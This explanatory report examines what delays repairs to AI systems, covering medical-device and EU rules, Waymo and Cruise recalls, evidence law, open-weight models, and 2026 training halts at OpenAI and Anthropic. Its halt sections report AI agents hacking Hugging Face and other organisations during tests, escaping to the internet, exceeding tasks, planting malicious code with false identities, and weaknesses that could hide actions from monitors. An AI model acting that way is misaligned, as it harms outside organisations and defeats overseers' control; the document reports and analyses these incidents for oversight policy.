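The campaign delayed the change only for subscribers who chose GPT-4o. It remained available to them in ChatGPT for about six months after its first removal, and they remained exposed to its faults. Everyone else had already moved to GPT-5. OpenAI says that complaints about tone and creativity also shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the protest may have improved the replacements. Nobody has shown whether these warmer models also brought back some of the emotional reliance.

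The weight that users' objections deserve depends partly on whom the fault harms. An adult who understands GPT-4o's weaknesses and still prefers it is mostly risking her own wellbeing, and she has a fair claim to decide for herself. A teenager in crisis may not be able to judge that risk. The argument from choice is weakest when the fault harms someone else, as it did the women whose photographs Grok's users wanted to edit. Those users lost a feature they liked when X restricted it, but the women had never agreed to have it used on their photographs.

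## When do safety rules delay a repair?

Even when users want a fault repaired and the developer has the repair ready, the law may require a new review before release. When a regulator approves a product in a fixed form, the approval covers the version the regulator examined and may no longer hold after a later change, including a repair.

This matters little for a product that stays the same for years. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that American regulators evaluate a medical device at one point in time and expect it to remain largely unchanged in use. But manufacturers of AI devices expect to keep changing them.

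### Changes to medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. A manufacturer can often sell a new device after filing a 510(k), a notification meant to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

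After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must file again for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device, or for a major change in its intended use. The test is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where any change affecting safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplementary application. For lesser changes, the manufacturer mainly has to keep a record.

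Improving a device also changes its effectiveness. If a tool misses bleeds in head scans, a repair that lets it find most of them is a significant change, so the repairs that matter most are among the most likely to need review. The FDA's separate guidance on software changes generally lets a manufacturer document a fix without a new review if the fix only returns the device to its cleared specification. This helps with programming errors, but less with a learned model that meets its specification and still fails patients whom nobody considered when writing the specification.

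### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them, and a regulator approves it in advance. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019. In December 2022 Congress wrote it into law by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no new 510(k) or supplementary application.

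The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It is not binding, unlike the statute. The December 2024 edition sets out the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how the changed device should perform.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks chosen beforehand.
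- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A plan can cover both updates that engineers make by hand and updates that software makes automatically as it learns. In a law firm's summary of the guidance, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that the manufacturer must implement the changes exactly as authorised.

Suppose a company sells a tool that looks for bleeding in adults' head scans, and an approved plan lets the company retrain the model for new brands of scanner. Under the plan's protocol, the retrained model must find at least 95% of bleeds on the new scanners and do no worse on the old ones. The test scans must come from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, in line with the FDA's general advice.

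Hospitals report that the tool finds only 80% of bleeds on one new scanner. The company collects scans from that scanner, retrains the model and tests it. The retrained model finds 96% of bleeds on the new scanner and does as well as before on the others. The company records the results, tells hospitals what has changed and releases the update without waiting for the FDA. If the retrained model had found only 93%, the company could not have released it under the plan, even though patients would have been better off with it than with the old model.

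Radiologists then notice a different fault. The tool misses small bleeds that are visible only by comparison with an earlier scan of the same patient. Engineers redesign the model to take two scans as input, and the new version works well in their tests. But the plan covers only retraining for new scanners, so this repair needs a new 510(k). If the filing and review take 120 days, and the old version misses three bleeds a day that the new one would find, that adds up to 360 missed bleeds. (All these figures are invented.) The company can reduce the harm by warning radiologists to compare the scans themselves.

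A plan therefore works best for faults that somebody foresaw. New scanners are easy to predict, but the need for a second scan became clear only in use. The company could ask for a much broader plan, but less specific changes would give the regulator less to examine.

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices don't use these plans, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites a figure that 10.2% of new AI clearances included one by 2025. The share among all authorised AI devices is probably lower, because the FDA authorised many of the roughly 1,450 on its list before plans were common.

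### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

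Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that keep learning after release. If the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation, they don't count as a substantial modification. This resembles the American plan, except that the changes don't always need a regulator's approval. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, which may take a lot of work but doesn't require waiting for anyone else. AI in products such as medical devices often needs assessment by an outside body.

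For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants might plan, in the first assessment, to retrain it every three months on recent applications, with limits on how far error rates may differ between men and women. If the tool starts undervaluing a new qualification, the next scheduled retraining corrects this within those limits, and no new assessment is needed. Applicants might later show that the tool marks people down for career breaks, and the provider might fix this by replacing the ranking model with one that reads work histories differently. The replacement probably needs a new assessment, because the provider hadn't planned it and it changes the tool's accuracy and perhaps its treatment of women.

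The AI Act's definition of substantial modification leaves open whether a change that only improves a system's compliance also "affects" that compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the regulation think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. An employer that substantially modifies the tool takes on the provider's legal duties, so it has a good reason to wait for the provider to make the repair.

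The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*. Most private systems already on the market by then will fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly. A provider of an old system might therefore prefer to filter out bad outputs rather than redesign the model that produces them.

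### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve each software update before release. A manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety defect, but the recall can consist of sending them new software.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars sometimes stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account. The software had long included features to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes calculated that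 a stopped car was blocking the school bus and should move.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which reached most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known incident, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a repair ahead of its normal schedule |
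| 5 to 17 November | The repair reaches every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo decides that the matter requires a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The repair reached the last car 56 days after the first known incident and 18 days after Waymo decided to release it. The recall procedure added no delay, because every car had the new software before Waymo filed the report. Waymo also owned all the cars, so it didn't have to persuade anyone to install the update.

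But violations continued. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. According to School Bus Fleet, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five violations after Waymo told it in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the repair.

That can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. On this preliminary account, the software had stopped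 correctly, and the person overseeing it made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The raw count may make the repair look worse than it was, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period since has lasted a year. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

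Waymo refused the school district's request to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company argued that it was already safer around school buses than human drivers. However, when it reported in a June 2026 recall that its cars could enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026), it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for two faults, including one in which cars had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

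### Can a repair count as an admission in court?

Companies may also delay a repair because they fear that a court will treat it as an admission of fault. If a company retrains its model after a patient sues over a bleed that the model missed, the patient's lawyer might argue that the retraining shows the model was defective.

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence limits this argument. If a measure would have made an earlier injury less likely, courts do not admit evidence of the measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep the fear of litigation from discouraging safety improvements. Since 1997 it has explicitly covered strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took care.

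Courts have applied the rule to recalls. In a case about a Bumbo baby seat, the trial judge excluded evidence related to a federal agency's investigation of a 2012 recall, according to the Fifth Circuit, which heard the appeal.

This protection is limited. A court may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it. The rule also covers only injuries that happened before the repair. If the company repairs the tool in March, the rule keeps the repair out of a case about an injury in February, but not out of a case about a patient injured in April at a hospital that hadn't yet received the update. A company that has begun a repair therefore has a reason to finish releasing it quickly.

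State rules can differ. Texas gives repairs almost the same protection, but allows a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser as proof of that defect, according to Texas Evidence's *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*. A company there might be more willing to repair a fault than to tell its customers about it. In *Ault v. International Harvester*, California's Supreme Court refused to extend the state's version of the rule to strict liability. According to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, the court believed that a large company worried about its reputation and future lawsuits would make the repair anyway.

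Developers also can't be sure which measures the federal rule protects. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) criticises the rule for not defining these measures, which has led courts to reach different results. Retraining a model after an injury seems clearly protected, but an internal report on the fault is harder to classify. The rule also applies only to evidence in court, so customers, journalists and regulators can still draw their own conclusions from a repair.

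### The case for reviewing repairs

An update caused Waymo's fault, which is the best argument for having someone examine updates before release. A repair can also introduce new faults, and its developer may be under pressure to finish it quickly. If nobody else tests the repair, any faults the developer missed will reach patients or passengers.

Whether review is worth the wait depends on how likely the repair is to be bad and how soon somebody would notice. In the head-scan example, waiting 120 days costs 360 missed bleeds. Suppose that a bad repair would miss 30 more bleeds a day than the old version, and that it would take 60 days to notice and roll back. It would then cause 1,800 extra missed bleeds. If review would catch every bad repair, immediate release is better on average only when the chance of a bad repair is below one in six:

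*360 / (360 + 1,800) = 1/6*

If the company could notice and roll back a bad repair within 6 days, the repair would cause only 180 extra missed bleeds, and the threshold would rise to two in three. The better a developer's monitoring, the weaker the case for making its repairs wait. A developer that overlooked the original fault for a year is a bad candidate for a faster route, even if its users need the repair urgently.

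Review also catches fewer problems than this calculation assumes. A reviewer could have tested whether Waymo's repaired software stayed stopped beside a bus. On 12 January, the software apparently would have stayed stopped if the remote assistant had answered correctly. To prevent that incident, the reviewer would have had to examine the remote assistants' work as well as the software.

### How much delay has approval caused?

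There is little evidence that approval has delayed repairs to AI systems. The FDA's rules clearly can cause delay, and the agency created change plans partly for that reason. But Dabek and colleagues counted the plans without measuring how long repairs were delayed. They reasonably call the low uptake a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, but manufacturers without a plan may have had repairs waiting or may have changed their devices very little.

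To measure the delay, researchers would need the dates when each repair passed the manufacturer's own tests and when hospitals received it. They would then need to compare devices that have a plan with devices that don't. Waymo's recall report contains most of the equivalent dates for its cars. There is nothing to measure yet under Europe's AI Act, because its duties for high-risk systems haven't begun.

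The claim about litigation is no better supported. Rule 407 rests on the assumption that companies would hold back repairs without it, while the California court assumed that large companies would make them anyway. Neither assumption is based on studies of AI developers. Long delays can also happen when no approval is required. The Australian government needed no regulator's permission to stop Robodebt and still took more than four years to do so.

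## What happens to updates after a serious incident?

A developer can stop its own updates without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These halts mostly stopped work on more capable models, though some also stopped testing. A halt on all training would delay any repair that involves retraining.

### The attack on Hugging Face

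Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked and broke into the company's systems. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

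On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. According to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), both companies partly blame this kind of training for their agents' behaviour. A model rewarded for finishing a task may learn to finish it by cheating or doing damage. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI brought in to investigate, concluded that the agents were trying to score well and did not have a longer-term scheme.

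OpenAI also moved resources to safety work, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company introduced monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. It did not tell the Australian government about the Medicare files until 10 September, after both the run and the release had gone ahead.

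### OpenAI's second halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the training run. According to the Press Trust of India, it also said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools such as a web browser. This went much further than its response in August. It was OpenAI's second halt in three months, as The Insider reported in *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. Shortly before the halt, it had also emerged that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites.

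During the 11-day halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. It repaired the faults, blocked internet access, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October.

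The exercise also led to a repair outside OpenAI. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February, but the fix went unreleased for months because nobody knew the error was a security risk. They released a new version after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

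OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had described several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

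### GPT-6.1 Astra

While the second halt was in force, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September relayed by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had become less honest and did not reliably keep to its authorised task.

OpenAI handled this regression better than the one in April 2025, when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o even though its testers were uneasy about it. This time the worse behaviour reached nobody outside the company. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have corrected faults in GPT-6 Astra, though it is unclear from public accounts whether it did. If so, shelving it delayed those corrections, unless OpenAI made them separately.

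### Anthropic's test incidents

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the computers of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, for which it had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a wrongly configured environment, run by an outside firm, had let the models reach the internet. It blames both its own operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The models also showed what Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. Nolan describes one of them, Claude Mythos 5, continuing to believe that it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

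Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026). If each incident was confined to one run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Spot checks are a poor way to find faults this rare, even serious ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given models internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs they took actions outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly developed software project and used false identities to influence the person in charge of it. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

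Anthropic responded by pausing outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly pausing its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also paused reinforcement learning in its riskiest training environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual check or an updated classifier (an automatic filter), according to the Russian article *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026).

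The external evaluations resumed with stricter rules. Anthropic asked the organisations that run them to block internet access by default, check the configuration before each test, define which actions are allowed and watch the model in real time. Anthropic's new classifier looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

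Stopping the evaluations also reduced oversight, because for several weeks outside testers had less opportunity to discover what Anthropic's unreleased models could do. The halt was still reasonable, since the tests had put other organisations at risk.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay calling for slower AI development and new laws. In it he announced several delays, which some news reports conflated.

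Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, because the classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough. In the passage that CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes, Amodei ties the end of this pause to better classifiers and gives no date. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. A model can do harm inside a company before any customer has access to it, as the summer's test incidents had shown.

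In the other main delay, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. He said the delay of at least six weeks was not due to a security incident or a credible concern about one. Anthropic may extend it if dissatisfied with its progress by January.

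Repair work appears to have sped up. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure does not show how serious the issues were, or how many the company would have fixed without a delay.

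Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable models. This limits one use of a new model and doesn't have to delay repairs to existing ones. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait.

He called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of lost progress would equal about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace. The loss is probably smaller, because the delay affects the pretraining of one model and Anthropic can keep improving others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models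 to improve safety* reports that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top Mythos and Fable models.

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose on the day of the announcement. They opened up roughly 7% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise alone does not show what investors thought of the delay, since a newly listed share can move for many reasons.

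### Did the halts delay any repairs?

None of the company statements, outside reviews or news reports cited here describes a safety repair that these halts delayed, and several describe repairs that staff made during the halts.

| Halt | What stopped | What happened to repairs | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning of its latest models | Resources moved to safety | After two weeks |
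| OpenAI's largest planned run | Reinforcement learning | No reported effect | 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Security repairs continued; testing was restricted | 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release | Any repairs in the new version were held back | No new date in the reports |
| Anthropic, after its test incidents | Riskiest training environments and some cybersecurity evaluations | Security repairs continued; outside testing was interrupted | Mostly by 31 August |
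| Anthropic's general release | Launches of new frontier models | Work on classifiers continued; any repairs in the new models were held back | When classifiers improve |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | More staff moved to safety and security | January 2027 at the earliest |

This is weak evidence that the halts delayed no repairs. The companies described what they had stopped only in general terms, and they had no obvious reason to publicise a delayed repair. To settle the matter, an investigator would need a list of the faults known before each halt, with their planned and actual repair dates.

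The effect of a halt also depends on the kind of update. A developer can still rewrite a chatbot's instructions or add a filter during a halt on all training, but a repair that needs reinforcement learning must stop. Suppose the insurer's claims system from the earlier example needs three more days of reinforcement learning when its developer halts all such training for 11 days. If the system makes 200 wrong decisions a day, the halt adds 2,200, unless the developer exempts the repair or the insurer's staff take over the claims.

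Halting evaluation can have a similar effect, because engineers need to test a repair before releasing it. Losing access to AI models would also slow down engineers who use them to find and fix faults. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by using agents to look for weaknesses during its September halt. A sensible halt would exempt corrective work that staff can do safely, though someone would have to stop teams from relabelling capability work as repairs.

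### Cruise

A halt can become permanent, as it did at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials and played a video of the crash, but did not tell them that the car had dragged her. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some of the meetings. It found no proof that staff had meant to deceive the officials, but it criticised Cruise's leadership and its combative attitude to regulators.

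California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars endangered the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change the software that controls how they respond after a collision, and promised to install the fix before any driverless car returned to service.

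Cruise never resumed carrying passengers without a driver. In November 2024 it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and the following month General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. General Motors gave commercial reasons, including the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash may not have been the only cause. But Cruise had a software fix within weeks and still could not restore its service, partly because regulators no longer trusted what it told them.

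Unlike Cruise, OpenAI and Anthropic halted without a regulator's order and could decide for themselves when to resume. People could also see that Cruise's driverless cars had left the streets, but they can't see whether a training run has stopped.

### Does a halt show that oversight works?

There is a good case that these halts count as effective oversight. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, someone noticed a problem, had the authority to stop valuable work and used it, which meets some of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. OpenAI also used its second halt to look for unknown faults, and found some. Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence than the summer halts, because by Amodei's account the company delayed pretraining before anything had gone wrong.

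But much of the record suggests that the halts were needed because oversight came too late. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible. OpenAI needed another halt in September, so its first one had not made its systems secure. Some of the remedies were simple precautions that the companies could have taken earlier, such as blocking internet access by default.

Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safeguards. When it did pause, it blamed a failure of operational security, so the pause looks more like a repair of its oversight than a routine part of it.

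More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if necessary. Roon, a popular commentator on X, suggested that the summer pauses were a success for the letter, but wanted companies to act before any loss of control next time. Anthropic's later decision to delay pretraining is closer to that.

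Both readings rely largely on the companies' own accounts, which outsiders had few ways to check. OpenAI announced the end of its September halt three weeks late. To judge the length of Anthropic's delay, an outsider would need to know when pretraining had really been due to start, and whether staff or computing power had moved to other capability work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions to slow down.

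Anthropic has tried to answer this concern by letting in outside evaluators. According to CyberScoop, they come from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, with "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the idea but argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. He also doubts that tests and audits will achieve much unless they have real consequences, and expects that companies can manipulate the risk reports they write about themselves.

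Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi's sharpest objection is that Amodei does not explain why the company would recognise this in time and then act on it. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argued that it had brought the industry closer to using AI models to build more capable successors.

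Outsiders can already check some of this, such as whether Anthropic releases a new frontier model, but they can't see which launch dates it has abandoned. METR's review of how fast Anthropic's models were improving shows that the company can open its internal data to outsiders when it wants to. With similar access, an evaluator could compare the planned start of pretraining with the computing records and check where the reassigned staff went. METR and Redwood could also repeat the tests that exposed the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring to see whether the repairs work.

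## What if the developer no longer controls every copy?

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o quickly because it controlled every copy in ChatGPT. Most corrections depend on this control, which lets a developer change a model once for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals for correcting deployed models to developers that have this control. They call restrictions on models that anyone can download "largely unenforceable".

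A developer can lose control of copies of a model when it publishes the weights, when other people modify them, when a manufacturer builds the model into devices that rarely receive updates, or when someone steals the model. The developer can usually still build and test a repair, but it will have difficulty getting the repair into every copy and confirming that it works there.

### Published weights

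An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, strengthen safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, or withdraw the model.

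The developer can still publish a repaired version and warn people about the old one. It can also ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove the old version. Removal stops new downloads from those sites, but existing copies remain, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. Many people use open models through companies that run them for customers. Such a company can move its customers to the repaired version, add a filter or stop offering the model. A cloud provider that rents out computers can also act if it knows what its customers are running.

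*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that computing infrastructure is a more promising place to intervene than the distribution of weights. This is most convincing for very large models, which need more hardware than most people own. But this advantage may not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Reuel and colleagues add that tools for monitoring hardware could also subject legitimate users to unreasonable surveillance.

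### How long old versions stay in use

Releasing a better version doesn't remove the old one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests to companies that host open models and found that the older DeepSeek-V3/R1 still received more requests than the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. A firm that has adjusted its prompts to one version and tested its product on it has good reason to keep using that version. According to the paper, however, its data can't show how quickly customers switch.

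Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied 323 open-source software projects that use openly available models. The projects changed which models they used in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, or about 14%. They changed ordinary software libraries three times as often. Developers also tended to add models rather than replace them, so an old model could stay in the product beside the new one. The low rate doesn't prove neglect, because many of the old models may have had no fault that needed repair.

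More direct evidence of neglected repairs comes from Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses where outsiders could reach Ollama. For each of five known security flaws, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later upgraded to a repaired one. Most of the improvement came from old addresses disappearing and new ones appearing with different versions.

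These figures probably overstate the neglect. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and a computer that upgrades Ollama and also changes address looks like a new one. The figures also cover only Ollama itself, not the models it runs. Still, people who don't update Ollama seem unlikely to replace a faulty model quickly.

It can also be hard to warn the people running these systems. The security company SentinelOne could not identify who was responsible for nearly a fifth of the infrastructure in *Silent Brothers*, its study of exposed Ollama servers. Cloud and hosting companies could help by contacting their own customers. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposure all belonged to such companies.

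None of these studies follows a faulty open model until people stop using it, so nobody can say from them how long that takes.

### Modified descendants

People often give an open model extra training for a particular task, and the retrained copy doesn't inherit later repairs to the original. Suppose a firm downloads a model in March and trains it to summarise medical notes. In May the developer publishes a repaired original. To get the repair, the firm has to repeat its training on the new version and test for regressions. If a hospital supplier has built on the firm's model, it has to wait for the firm. The repair goes no further if anyone in this chain has stopped maintaining their version.

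Other people modify models to remove the safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they can train a model on harmful tasks, undo its safety training or delete code that blocks harmful uses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that people have already modified many open models in this way. Releasing a repaired version doesn't help against these models, because the people running them don't want it.

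Safety training is easy to undo partly because it often leaves the underlying abilities in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that extra training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can do, and that a little more training can revive an ability that seemed lost. It proposes filtering dangerous material out of the original training data so that the model never learns it. A developer has to do this before release, so it doesn't help with copies already in circulation.

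*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that closed models have the same weakness, since researchers used extra training to attack the safeguards of both OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open Llama 2. Open weights are therefore not the only problem, but OpenAI could delete a modified model on its own computers or close the training service, while Meta had no such power over copies of Llama 2.

A descendant can also be more dangerous than the original. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two share a base model and that every gain came from later training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so an outsider with enough skill, data and computing power could have attempted something similar. Tests at release therefore can't establish how dangerous a model's descendants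 will be.

### Models inside devices

Cars, cameras, phones and medical equipment can run models on their own chips. If a device accepts updates over the internet, its manufacturer can send a repaired model. Unlike Waymo, which owned all its cars, a manufacturer that has sold its devices may have to persuade each owner to install the update. Some devices may lack the memory for a new model, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting them or closed down. The remaining options are a warning, a physical recall, or a request that owners switch off the faulty feature.

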